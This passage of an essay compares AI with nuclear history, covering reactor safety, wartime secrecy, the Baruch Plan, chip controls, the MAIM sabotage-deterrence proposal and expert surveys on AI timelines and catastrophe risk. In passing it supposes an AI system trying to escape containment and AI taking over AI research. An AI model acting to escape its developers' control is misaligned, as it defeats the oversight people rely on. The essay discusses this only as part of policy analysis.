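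Today's fission reactors are closer to AI in this respect, because one can produce cheap electricity for years and still be unsafe. Dafoe and Russell used them to answer the complaint that people who discuss AI's risks forget its benefits. They wrote that engineers who study how a reactor might melt down are not forgetting that reactors produce electricity. They also thought Chernobyl had shown how unwise it was to claim that a powerful technology carried no risk.

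In April 1986, operators at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union, were testing a poorly designed reactor when the reaction passed the limit that Fermi had been careful not to reach. Prompt neutrons alone then sustained the reaction, and its power shot up within seconds. Pushing in the control rods made things worse at first because their graphite tips briefly raised *k*. The operators' main means of stopping the reaction failed even though nothing in the reactor was trying to defeat it, unlike in Yudkowsky's example of bricks that shove the rod back out.

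But people who think AI is controllable can cite the history of nuclear power as fairly as their opponents can. Fermi's team deliberately started a self-sustaining chain reaction in the middle of Chicago, succeeded on the first attempt, and shut it down the same day. More than 400 reactors now supply roughly a tenth of the world's electricity. Engineers designed most of them to slow down when they overheat, put them inside strong containment buildings, and changed equipment and training after each serious accident. For the same amount of electricity, nuclear power has killed far fewer people than coal, even including Chernobyl. Where fear of reactors led utilities to burn more coal, more people died as a result. This history supports Zuckerberg's complaint about doomsday scenarios better than his own remarks about self-driving cars do.

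Yudkowsky's reply is that Fermi understood neutrons before he pulled out the control rod, while AI developers understand their systems much less well. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that a company can limit what a system is allowed to do without understanding how it works, just as a containment building works whatever caused the reactor to fail. Both arguments have some force, but a containment building doesn't have to hold something that is trying to get out, as an AI system might.

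The other reply is that nuclear engineers learned a good deal from Chernobyl because the harm, though terrible, was limited, and other engineers and reactors remained to benefit from the lesson. If the harm from AI accidents is also limited, AI developers can be expected to learn from them as the nuclear industry did, though only after people have been harmed. Bostrom argued that the harm from the worst AI accident might not be limited.

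## The nuclear comparison as a guide to policy

If an accident with AI might leave nobody able to learn from it, people have to choose safeguards in advance. Physicists and officials faced a similar problem in the 1940s. They tried to keep a discovery secret, warned their government about an arms race, and proposed handing the bomb to an international body. Most of these efforts failed, and since about 2015 researchers have studied them to work out which policies might succeed for AI.

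### Secrecy

Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction in 1933 and told few people about it. He applied for a patent and in 1936 gave it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, as the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022). When news of fission reached Szilard in January 1939, he expected other physicists to see the same possibility, and he meant to ask Enrico Fermi in New York and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to keep quiet. A bad cold delayed him. Only two people had thought of a chain reaction in the previous six years, but now Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all did within about a week.

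Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish. Joliot-Curie's team refused, and its April 22 paper in *Nature* showed that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. A week later German officials met in secret to discuss fission, and the war office started a project.

People worried about AI have cited Szilard as someone who foresaw a dangerous technology and reduced the risk. Katja Grace examined this claim for MIRI. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she found that his patent neither kept the idea secret nor brought it to the military's attention. His later requests for secrecy did keep many sensitive results unpublished, until Joliot-Curie's refusal largely ended the effort and prompted several powers to start weapons programs. Grace concluded that Szilard probably slowed the German project somewhat, though this may not have mattered because the Germans fell far behind for other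 reasons.

One of Szilard's successes shows how hard it is to measure the benefit of secrecy. Most early reactors needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that uranium absorbs them more readily. Fermi found that graphite would work, and Szilard stopped him from publishing the result. German physicists measured graphite inaccurately, rejected it, and relied on heavy water from a single plant, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. But Soviet physicists had published correct figures for graphite in a prominent journal, and the Germans apparently never noticed. Fermi's paper might have changed the German program, or the Germans might have missed it too.

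Szilard needed the agreement of everyone likely to make the discovery, and one refusal was enough to defeat him. He was dealing with a few laboratories and knew most of their leaders. Anyone who tried the same with AI would have to persuade thousands of researchers, many of them at competing companies.

Government-imposed secrecy did not work well either. The head of the Soviet bomb program reviewed about 3,000 pages of stolen documents in 1944 alone. Soviet scientists also guessed from the secrecy itself that the Americans were building a bomb, because the names of prominent physicists had disappeared from the journals. In August 1945 the American government published an official account of the project, the Smyth Report, to show what scientists could discuss in public. The first version contained a sentence about a problem that can stall a reactor. Officials removed it from the next version,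 and Soviet readers who compared the two learned that the Americans regretted publishing it.

Ord estimates that key ideas leaked from the American and British programs between two months and two years after each breakthrough. He uses this to argue against a proposed plan for AI in which a leading group first builds a very capable system, then pauses to make it safe before anyone catches up. Even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, he thinks rivals would be close enough behind to leave almost no time for the pause. Safety research therefore has to happen alongside the rest of AI development.

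Only the Soviet Union spied this successfully, and it could recruit from communist circles at universities such as Cambridge. Ord acknowledges this but still guesses that spying will keep working. His estimate also concerns ideas rather than finished weapons. By October 1945 the Soviet Union had a very detailed description of the plutonium bomb, but it did not test one until August 1949, because it also had to find uranium and build reactors. An AI company's rivals might likewise know what to do but lack the computers to do it.

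But AI is easier to steal in another way, because the weights of a trained model, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are the finished product and fit on a few disks. A spy at Los Alamos could copy the blueprints but could hardly have taken a working bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) notes that the release of weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

### Scientists who gave advice

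On June 11, 1945, five weeks before the first nuclear test, seven scientists at the University of Chicago sent a secret report to the Secretary of War. James Franck, a German-born physicist, chaired the group, and Szilard was a member. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the United States could not rely on secrecy for more than a few years, since Russian scientists had understood the basic facts by 1940. Buying up the world's uranium would fail because Russia covered a fifth of the Earth's land and surely had some of its own. A larger stockpile would not protect the country either, because an enemy who feared being outgunned would be more tempted to strike first.

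The remaining option was an international agreement, which would require other countries to trust the Americans. Franck and his colleagues thought that a surprise attack on a Japanese city would destroy that trust, so they proposed showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations "on the desert or a barren island". They added that even readers who had no hope of an agreement should want to delay using the bomb, because its use would start the arms race and a delay would give the United States a longer head start.

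The Franck Report expected that, without an agreement, the arms race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration" and other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American lead. The Soviet test came four years later. General Groves, who knew far more about the bomb project than most of the report's signatories, told magazine readers in 1948 that Soviet industry could not come close to matching the American achievement, comparing it to an oxcart racing an automobile.

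The scientists were right but had little influence. On June 21 the committee in charge of atomic policy decided that the United States should use the bomb on Japan without warning. Its scientific panel, which included Oppenheimer and Fermi, had reported that no technical demonstration was likely to end the war. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), neither group seriously considered the advice on international control.

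In 1944, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr personally urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and negotiate before anyone used it. Ord writes that Bohr convinced Roosevelt, but Churchill then blocked the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, say that Bohr only thought he had convinced Roosevelt. In their account, Roosevelt disliked disagreeing with people to their faces, and the main effect of the meeting was to make him wonder whether Bohr was a security risk. If they are right, scientists may badly misjudge their own influence on political leaders.

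Ord thinks that shutting the scientists out of policy was a large mistake, because they did much of the best thinking on the subject and politicians spent very little time on it. But he admits that the scientists' political efforts did not obviously do good overall. Many had joined the project to get the bomb before Hitler did, and they produced the designs that Soviet spies carried to Moscow.

### The plan to give up the bomb

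In January 1946 the State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal to draft a plan for international control of atomic energy. Oppenheimer led its technical advisers. The advisers thought inspection alone would fail because, if countries could legally run plants that make bomb material, inspectors would have to judge what each plant was for. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report instead proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own every uranium mine and refinery in the world and have a monopoly on dangerous work. Countries could still run power stations, with fuel from the Authority. Any secret enrichment plant would then be a violation, whatever its purpose.

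The advisers also considered what would happen if the arrangement collapsed. They wanted the Authority's plants spread among countries in a "strategic balance", so that no country could gain a decisive lead by seizing the plants on its own soil. Their weakest idea was to "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another form of the element, which they hoped would prevent anyone from easily making a bomb from it. Other scientists criticized this idea within weeks, and it has not worked.

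Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan, but Baruch refused to be a mere "messenger boy" for other people's ideas. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the original report as relying on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment. Baruch's version added swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and would have abolished the UN Security Council veto on atomic matters. He also wanted a survey of Soviet uranium as an early step, while the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. On June 14 he told the United Nations that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005).

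Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, the veto would stay, and each country would punish its own violators. Only the United States had any bombs, so it would have to disarm first and trust the others afterward. In December ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The number of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

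Zaidi and Dafoe looked for lessons in this episode because it is one of the few times that people inside a government with a monopoly on a powerful weapon seriously considered giving it up. They found that a radical plan can become official policy when a technology is spectacular enough and ordinary politics seems to have failed. But the support may be shallow. Baruch and his team wanted only a deal that required no substantial compromise from the United States, and when they could not get one, they rejected international control altogether. By mid-1946, both the Truman administration and the Soviets were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

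They also identify an obstacle that better diplomacy could not have removed. The Americans wanted enough inspection to be sure that the Soviet Union had no secret bomb program, but inspection that thorough would also have shown the Americans where to drop their bombs. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, compared the negotiations to a card game in which Baruch was asking to see the Soviet Union's only two cards before deciding whether to go on playing. The cards were American ignorance of Soviet research and of Soviet uranium.

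This obstacle could easily recur with AI. An inspector who can confirm that a data center is not training a forbidden system may also learn how its owners train permitted ones, and where the building is most vulnerable.

Writers disagree about how much Baruch's own changes mattered. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz summarizes, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to secure American dominance, and that countries will not accept AI proposals that lock in a rival's lead. This advice is sensible, but the history only weakly supports it. Historians think Stalin would probably have refused any plan, even a fairer one, because he was set on having a bomb and opposed foreign inspectors. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the Soviets had put atomic energy last on a long agenda in Moscow in December 1945.

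*you need to know about the baruch plan*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong about superintelligence, treats the Soviet test of 1949 as the end of the chance for a central atomic authority. Zaidi and Dafoe's evidence suggests that this chance had ended by the middle of 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, if it ever existed. Anyone who hopes that a shock will make governments cooperate on AI would probably need a finished plan before the shock.

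### Non-proliferation and computer chips

The next major attempt was much less ambitious. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them for the time being and promised to negotiate disarmament. Other members agreed never to acquire them. In return they could have nuclear power, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would check that they did not divert material to bombs. Nearly every country joined. India, Pakistan and Israel did not, North Korea left, and all four have nuclear weapons. Still, there are only nine nuclear powers, far fewer than many officials expected in the early 1960s.

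Boudreaux and colleagues think the treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. They doubt that the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until those powers agree on what a stable situation would look like.

Several writers want to control AI by controlling its inputs, as the nuclear treaty does with uranium and plutonium. The obvious input is the advanced computer chip, since only a few companies can make one. In "Chips for Peace", O'Keefe proposes that leading countries regulate their own most capable systems, share the benefits widely, and jointly keep chips from states that refuse to join. The name comes from Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" program of the 1950s. Critics of such clubs point out that they divide the world into haves and have-nots, a long-standing complaint about the nuclear treaty.

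The wartime attempt to corner uranium is a closer but less encouraging precedent for chip controls. By the end of the war, the United States and Britain controlled about 90 percent of the world's high-grade ore, and Groves thought the Soviet Union would need a revolution in extraction techniques to use the ore it had. This hindered the Soviets but did not stop them, because low-grade ore is common and they captured some uranium in Germany. Chip controls might likewise delay a determined rival by some years. They could work better than the uranium effort because advanced chip factories are much harder to obtain than low-grade ore, but inspectors cannot detect chips by their radiation, and a trained model can be copied to chips anywhere.

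### Arms control for military AI

The best-known proposal for an arms treaty on AI relied on a difference between AI and nuclear weapons. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without meaningful human control. Musk and Hawking signed, as did LeCun, so both sides of the wider debate supported it. The signers argued that, unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons needed "no costly or hard-to-obtain raw materials" and would therefore become cheap and common, "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They feared that terrorists and dictators would soon be able to buy them.

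This is a good argument for acting early, but the same fact makes a ban harder to enforce. Inspectors can watch the few places that enrich uranium. A drone that needs a human operator may become autonomous after a software update, with no change visible from outside.

Edward Geist, who had reviewed Bostrom's book the year before, replied to the campaign in *It's already too late to stop the AI arms race* (Geist, 2016). He thought a ban on autonomous weapons would miss some of the riskiest military uses of AI, which do not choose or attack targets but might, for example, analyze intelligence or advise commanders. Since the race had already begun, he wanted researchers to help manage it by tracking new AI weapons and holding unofficial talks with their counterparts abroad (Track II diplomacy). Such contacts among scientists helped prepare for nuclear treaties during the Cold War.

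Matthijs Maas reached a similar view in a 2019 article on the lessons of nuclear weapons. According to Hatz, he thought military uses of AI could produce an arms race, but he did not think AI competition as a whole should be called one, because most AI is not a weapon. Like Geist, he emphasized what shared norms and expert communities can achieve when formal verification is not feasible. These hopes are modest enough that most differences between AI and nuclear weapons don't undermine them, but they are hard to test because nobody knows how a government would have behaved without the norm.

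Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, think a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible but that countries might agree on specific limits. For a limit to hold, countries must want it and be able to verify compliance. CNAS's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) compares nuclear with chemical weapons to show why the first condition matters. Both are horrifying, but most countries have given up poison gas, which rarely decides a war, while no major power has given up nuclear weapons. By this reasoning, governments will be least willing to limit the AI systems that give them the largest advantage.

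A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet Union's SS-20 missile but not its SS-25, and inspectors could not tell the two apart from outside. The missiles carried different warheads, so experts built a detector that distinguished them by the neutrons they gave off. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that no comparable detector exists for AI. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings, but the methods are not yet reliable enough for experts to agree on the results, let alone rival governments.

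Baker, whose 2023 study Hatz also covers, is more hopeful. He argues that inspectors could count and monitor chips instead of trying to read software, and that this might make verification no harder than some problems nuclear inspectors have solved. His approach suits limits on training very large models but would do little about autonomous drones, which can run on ordinary chips.

Nuclear arms control has been weakening while people recommend it as a model for AI. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, notes that several nuclear arms control treaties had collapsed in recent years, and New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026. After Trump and Xi met in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written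 statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026).

### "Ridiculous"

At the World AI Cannes Festival in February 2024, three people debated whether the comparison made sense. *AI vs. Nuclear Weapons* (Wodecki, 2024) reports that Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said humanity already treats some technologies, such as human cloning, with special care and does not allow open-source nuclear research. Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics, answered that a nuclear weapon is one application of a wider technology, whereas AI has many applications. LeCun, by then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the comparison "ridiculous". He said AI makes people smarter, "whereas nuclear weapons are designed to wipe out entire cities".

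LeCun is right about what the two technologies are for, but Brakel was worried about accidents and misuse, and knowing a product's purpose helps little in judging either risk. Rossi has a stronger objection, that AI is a general-purpose technology used throughout the economy, like electricity. Atomic energy also had peaceful uses, and the planners of 1946 did not want to ban it, but no nuclear power station existed yet, so strict control would have done the economy almost no harm. AI is already in commercial use in most industries. Both Rossi and LeCun accepted rules for AI products and opposed rules for research. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report rejected that distinction for atomic energy, and under its plan the Authority would have done the dangerous research itself.

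Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, whom Fujimoto and Benz cite, pointed out in 2023 that governments built the bomb while private companies build AI, that bombs are physical while AI is digital, and that AI may change faster than diplomats can negotiate. Zaidi and Dafoe add that additional nuclear weapons bring little benefit once a country can be sure of destroying any attacker. A country with enough submarines gains little from another thousand warheads, so it can accept a limit. AI has no obvious point at which further improvement stops being useful, which may make limits on it harder to accept.

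Hiroshima did less to unite governments in fear of the bomb than many writers suggest when they object that AI has had no such event. The bombing made people everywhere take the danger seriously and made the plans of 1946 politically possible. But it also proved to Stalin that a bomb would work, and he immediately expanded his program. An AI disaster could have the same two effects, especially if it showed how powerful the technology was.

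### What the comparison is good for

Hatz's review is the fullest defense of the comparison. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language works that draw on nuclear history to give advice about AI, and found 43. They fall into four problem areas, including the early history told above and rivalry between states. On rivalry, Stafford and colleagues combined a model of the nuclear arms race with one of companies racing for a patent. They found that better safety research can raise the overall risk, because competitors respond by deploying immature systems sooner. Ding studied how the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Complex devices were harder to share than simple ones because engineers had to work closely together and reveal sensitive details, which took more trust.

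Works in the third area propose international institutions, and the most popular model is an IAEA for AI. Most works that discuss this model also list reasons it would not work as it stands, since the agency's inspectors account for physical material and have struggled to make determined governments comply.

The remaining works deal with domestic safety rules and are the most optimistic. Some recommend that AI developers, like the operators of nuclear plants, should have to show in advance that certain risks are below a set limit. Others look at nuclear liability law, which typically makes a plant's operator liable for an accident even if a supplier's faulty part caused it, requires insurance, and caps total liability. These proposals depend least on AI resembling a bomb. They also use aviation, medicine and finance as models, and would be much the same if nuclear weapons had never been built.

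Hatz's main finding is that the comparison is useful even if AI and nuclear technology are not closely alike. It gives writers precise terms for strategy, such as "deterrence" and "stability". It also helps them recognize policies to avoid, either because they have failed before or because they would fail for AI, given how it differs from nuclear technology. Radical ideas become easier to discuss too, since serious people once proposed putting all dangerous nuclear work under international ownership. She concludes that critics who list differences between the technologies have missed these uses.

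This narrows the claim more than it answers the critics. Most of them objected to proposals to copy nuclear institutions, and Hatz largely agrees with them about that. Her method also favors her conclusion. She left out works that discuss the comparison without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, or that give no advice about AI. That was reasonable for a review of lessons, but it means her 43 works include few by people who dismissed the comparison without examining it further. McNamara describes some of these people, who think the comparison distracts from the new rules that AI needs.

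The uses she lists still require some likeness, though of a more limited kind. The failure of the Baruch Plan is a warning for AI only if whatever caused it could happen again. Inspections could again expose a country to attack, so that part of the warning applies to AI. But Stalin's personal determination to have a bomb cannot recur, so the plan's failure alone is weak evidence about AI. The radical proposals of 1946 show that governments can be brought to discuss such ideas, but not that the ideas would work. The vocabulary of deterrence depends most on likeness, because a word such as "deterrence" implies a theory about when threats succeed.

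### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hatz's own example of borrowed vocabulary is *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. It adapts the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because the other would survive long enough to destroy it in return. The proposal calls its version "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. If one country tried to dominate the others through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, with cyberattacks or, if those failed, physical attacks on data centers. Each country would know this and so would not make the attempt.

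The proposal has an advantage over many others because it needs no treaty. Governments already break into one another's computers, and the largest data centers are easy to see from space. If a country believed that a rival's superintelligence would leave it defenseless, it might well resort to sabotage even if no one had written a theory about it.

The threat of sabotage works differently from the threat of nuclear retaliation, however. Retaliation can wait until after an attack, which would be obvious, but sabotage has to come beforehand, so the saboteur must know what the rival is doing, judge correctly how close it is, and succeed in time. Analysts at RAND, an American research organization, were among those who questioned the comparison soon after the proposal appeared. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that a late sign of danger, such as AI taking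 over AI research, would leave rivals too little chance to detect it and respond. That change is happening gradually, so an outsider would struggle to tell when it crossed a line.

Sabotage is also a much milder punishment than nuclear attack. Suppose a government values success at 100 and would lose 20 if saboteurs wrecked its data centers. It will go ahead unless it thinks the chance of sabotage is above five in six, the point at which the expected loss exceeds the expected gain. If it instead risked a nuclear attack on its cities, with a loss of 1,000, a chance of about one in eleven would be enough to stop it. Nuclear deterrence can therefore work even when a government doubts that the other side would retaliate. Deterrence by sabotage works only if the sabotage is very likely to succeed, and a government that loses its data centers can rebuild them and try again.

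A physical attack on another nuclear power's data centers might also start the kind of war that deterrence is supposed to prevent. A government that fears such a war may hesitate to attack, and its rival may count on that hesitation.

MAIM requires data centers to stay vulnerable to sabotage, whereas in the Cold War each side was more secure when the other could not destroy its missiles, because then neither had a reason to strike first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want companies to protect their models' weights from thieves and terrorists, but some of the guards, isolated networks and vetted staff that would stop thieves would also stop saboteurs.

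## The dispute over timing and the rival expert surveys

Planning for sabotage, chip controls or inspections makes sense only if very capable AI could arrive fairly soon. In the 2010s many AI researchers thought it was much further off. The public argument about dates confused the question of when human-level AI would arrive with whether a danger that might be decades away deserved work now. A person can expect human-level AI in 2080 and still want to start on the problem, or expect it in 2030 and think it will be harmless.

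Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, made the best-known remark on the subject. In a February 2015 interview, which Jezebel's *The case against killer robots* quotes, he said he did not try to stop AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He said colonists there might be dying of pollution in a few hundred years, but it was "just not productive to work on that right now". AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, he said, but he did not yet know how to do anything useful about it.

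Ng used the comparison again at a San Francisco conference in March 2016, where, according to Fortune (2016), he applied it to killer robots and added that he did not object to committees on the subject but did not want to sit on one. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he applied it to "evil superintelligence". Weapons that choose their own targets were much closer in 2016 than superintelligence was.

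Russell replied in his 2019 book that Ng's comparison ignored how much money and talent was already going into developing more capable AI. He thought a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe or eat there. This is a good answer to the claim that the danger is remote, but a weaker one to Ng's other claim, that nobody knew how to work on it. If useful research cannot begin until the machine exists, waiting makes sense however bad the danger is.

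Ng turned out to be partly right. Some safety research of those years dealt with idealized agents that have little in common with today's language models. But in 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train a system on people's judgments of its behavior instead of a written objective. OpenAI later used this approach to make ChatGPT follow instructions.

### What Müller and Bostrom found

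Bostrom and Müller had already asked AI researchers when they expected human-level AI, polling four groups in 2012 and 2013. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Bostrom and Müller also asked how good or bad the long-run result would be for humanity, with "extremely bad" meaning an existential catastrophe. The dates below are medians, and the last column is an average.

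| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Chance of "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI researchers | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 8% |
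| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 18% |

Attendees of the conferences on artificial general intelligence supplied 42 percent of the replies and believed that the field should return to building general AI. Their answers pulled the combined date for an even chance of human-level AI forward to 2040. The most-cited researchers said 2050. These researchers put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 21 percent, compared with 31 percent for all respondents, and the chance of a good outcome at 60 percent. They were also less sure that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within 30 years, giving it a median chance of 50 percent, compared with 90 percent among the conference attendees.

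The medians leave out respondents who ticked "never". Only 4 percent ticked it when asked for the date of an even chance, but 16.5 percent did when asked for the date of a 90 percent chance, so counting them would have made the median 90 percent date later.

A bigger worry is that the people who replied may have differed from those who did not. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the field's early decades, refused to take part and called the questionnaire "biased" and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them to answer, and three did. The two from the most-cited group expected human-level AI earlier than that group's median, which is mildly reassuring, but three replies cannot rule out a bias. Müller and Bostrom said they wanted to gauge opinion, not make well-founded predictions.

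### Etzioni's survey and the reply

Etzioni doubted that these groups were representative of the field. In March 2016 AAAI, the main American association of AI researchers, sent a one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, whom it elects for sustained contributions to AI. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains "in practically every field" and asked when we would achieve it. Of the 80 fellows who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent more than 25 years, and 25 percent never.

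In September Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that more than nine in ten fellows saw no foreseeable threat.

Dafoe and Russell replied that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, which did ask, more than half of the most-cited researchers who answered gave at least a 15 percent chance to a bad or extremely bad outcome. Russell had himself chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey, and then found it counted as evidence that he was not worried. Bostrom did not expect superintelligence soon either. He thought the experts in his own survey had put too little probability on late dates, and he had written in *Superintelligence* that his argument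 did not depend on a breakthrough being near.

The two surveys do not conflict, because they asked different questions. Etzioni's 25 years ran until March 2041. A researcher with the median views of Müller and Bostrom's most-cited group would see a 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2024 and a 50 percent chance by 2050. If the probability rises in a straight line between those dates, it reaches about 36 percent by 2041. This researcher would give superintelligence only an even chance of following within 30 years, so the chance of superintelligence by 2041 must be below 18 percent. Of Etzioni's four options, the researcher would naturally choose "more than 25 years", and could still think that the eventual result might be a catastrophe.

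Some disagreement may remain, since a quarter of the fellows said superintelligence would "never" be achieved. Superintelligence is harder to achieve than human-level AI, so their answer does not contradict the earlier survey, but the fellows may also have been more skeptical than the people Müller and Bostrom surveyed.

Dafoe and Russell overstated their case in places. Only 29 of the most-cited researchers had replied, so "more than half" of them could mean as few as 15 people. They also suggested that Etzioni could just as easily have reported that 75 percent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable, but people can expect something to happen someday without thinking it inevitable. The magazine described Dafoe only as a Yale professor, but he was also a research associate at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, which mentioned this in its notice of the exchange. This affiliation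 does not affect the argument, which anyone can check against the two questionnaires.

They ended their discussion of dates by arguing that, by Etzioni's logic, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change if most experts think those are more than 25 years away. The comparison shows that a danger's distance in time is, by itself, a poor reason to ignore it. But climate scientists know what causes the harm and what would reduce it, so Ng could accept the comparison and still say that he did not know where to begin with AI.

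In a friendly response on November 2, Etzioni apologized for quoting an anonymous fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He maintained that his article had offered "unique data" and said of the remaining differences that "time will tell". He did not defend the inference from "more than 25 years" to "not a threat", which was the main target of Dafoe and Russell's criticism.

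### Asking the machine learning researchers

While Etzioni was preparing his article, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts was running a larger survey with Dafoe and other colleagues. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) wrote to all 1,634 authors from two leading machine learning conferences of 2015. The invitation did not mention the subject, to avoid attracting people with strong views. They received replies from 352 researchers.

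Their definition was stricter than Müller and Bostrom's. It required machines that could, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Taken together, the researchers gave this a 10 percent chance within 9 years and a 50 percent chance within 45, or by about 2061. The median estimate was 5 percent for an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, and 20 percent for an extremely good one.

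The dates depended heavily on the wording. Grace and her colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task, and others when they would be able to do every job. The forecast for an even chance was 45 years for tasks and 122 for jobs, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports that the median chance within 20 years was 10 percent for all tasks and 0.01 percent for all jobs. The people asked about jobs had first considered truck drivers, surgeons and other particular workers, which may have made the obstacles more vivid. Forecasts also varied with where the researchers had studied. Those with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected machines to do every task in 30 years, and those with degrees from North America in 74.

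*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) may show the same effect. The Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh put Müller and Bostrom's question to 200 authors from AI conferences and 101 roboticists. The median date for an even chance was 2061 among the AI authors and 2065 among the roboticists, compared with 2039 among readers of a news website. Walsh suspected that Müller and Bostrom had relied too much on enthusiasts for general AI. That probably explains part of the difference between the surveys, but his own respondents had just judged whether machines could take over each of 70 occupations, which may have made them more cautious.

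Grace's survey also separated two questions that Ng and Etzioni had treated as one, whether AI risk was an important problem and whether researchers should work on it now. Respondents read Russell's argument from Edge about objectives that leave out things people value. Seventy percent said it pointed to at least a moderately important problem, but 63 percent thought working on this problem now was less valuable than working on other problems in AI. If the same people answered both questions, at least 33 percent must have thought the problem was important but could wait, which was roughly Ng's position.

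The surveyed researchers' own forecasts are a reason to doubt that work on AI safety could wait. If solving the problem takes 20 years, a straight line between their 10 percent chance in 9 years and their 50 percent chance in 45 gives about a 22 percent chance that machines able to do every task would arrive first. That is a much less remote prospect than overpopulation on Mars, though whether the risk is acceptable depends on what one expects the machines to do.

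### Later rounds

Researchers' forecasts changed little at first. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), based on a survey in late 2019, found an even chance of human-level AI by 2060. People who had also answered in 2016 moved their forecast from 2062 to 2076, though the group was too small for the change to mean much. Grace's next survey, in 2022, also gave 2060.

After ChatGPT appeared, researchers' forecast for when machines could do every task became 13 years earlier in a single year. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 2,778 researchers surveyed in October 2023 gave an even chance of this happening by 2047. The forecast for machines that could do every job moved from 2164 to 2116. That still left a gap of nearly 70 years between tasks and jobs, which nobody has explained convincingly.

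Respondents' median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent in both 2016 and 2023. In 2023, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

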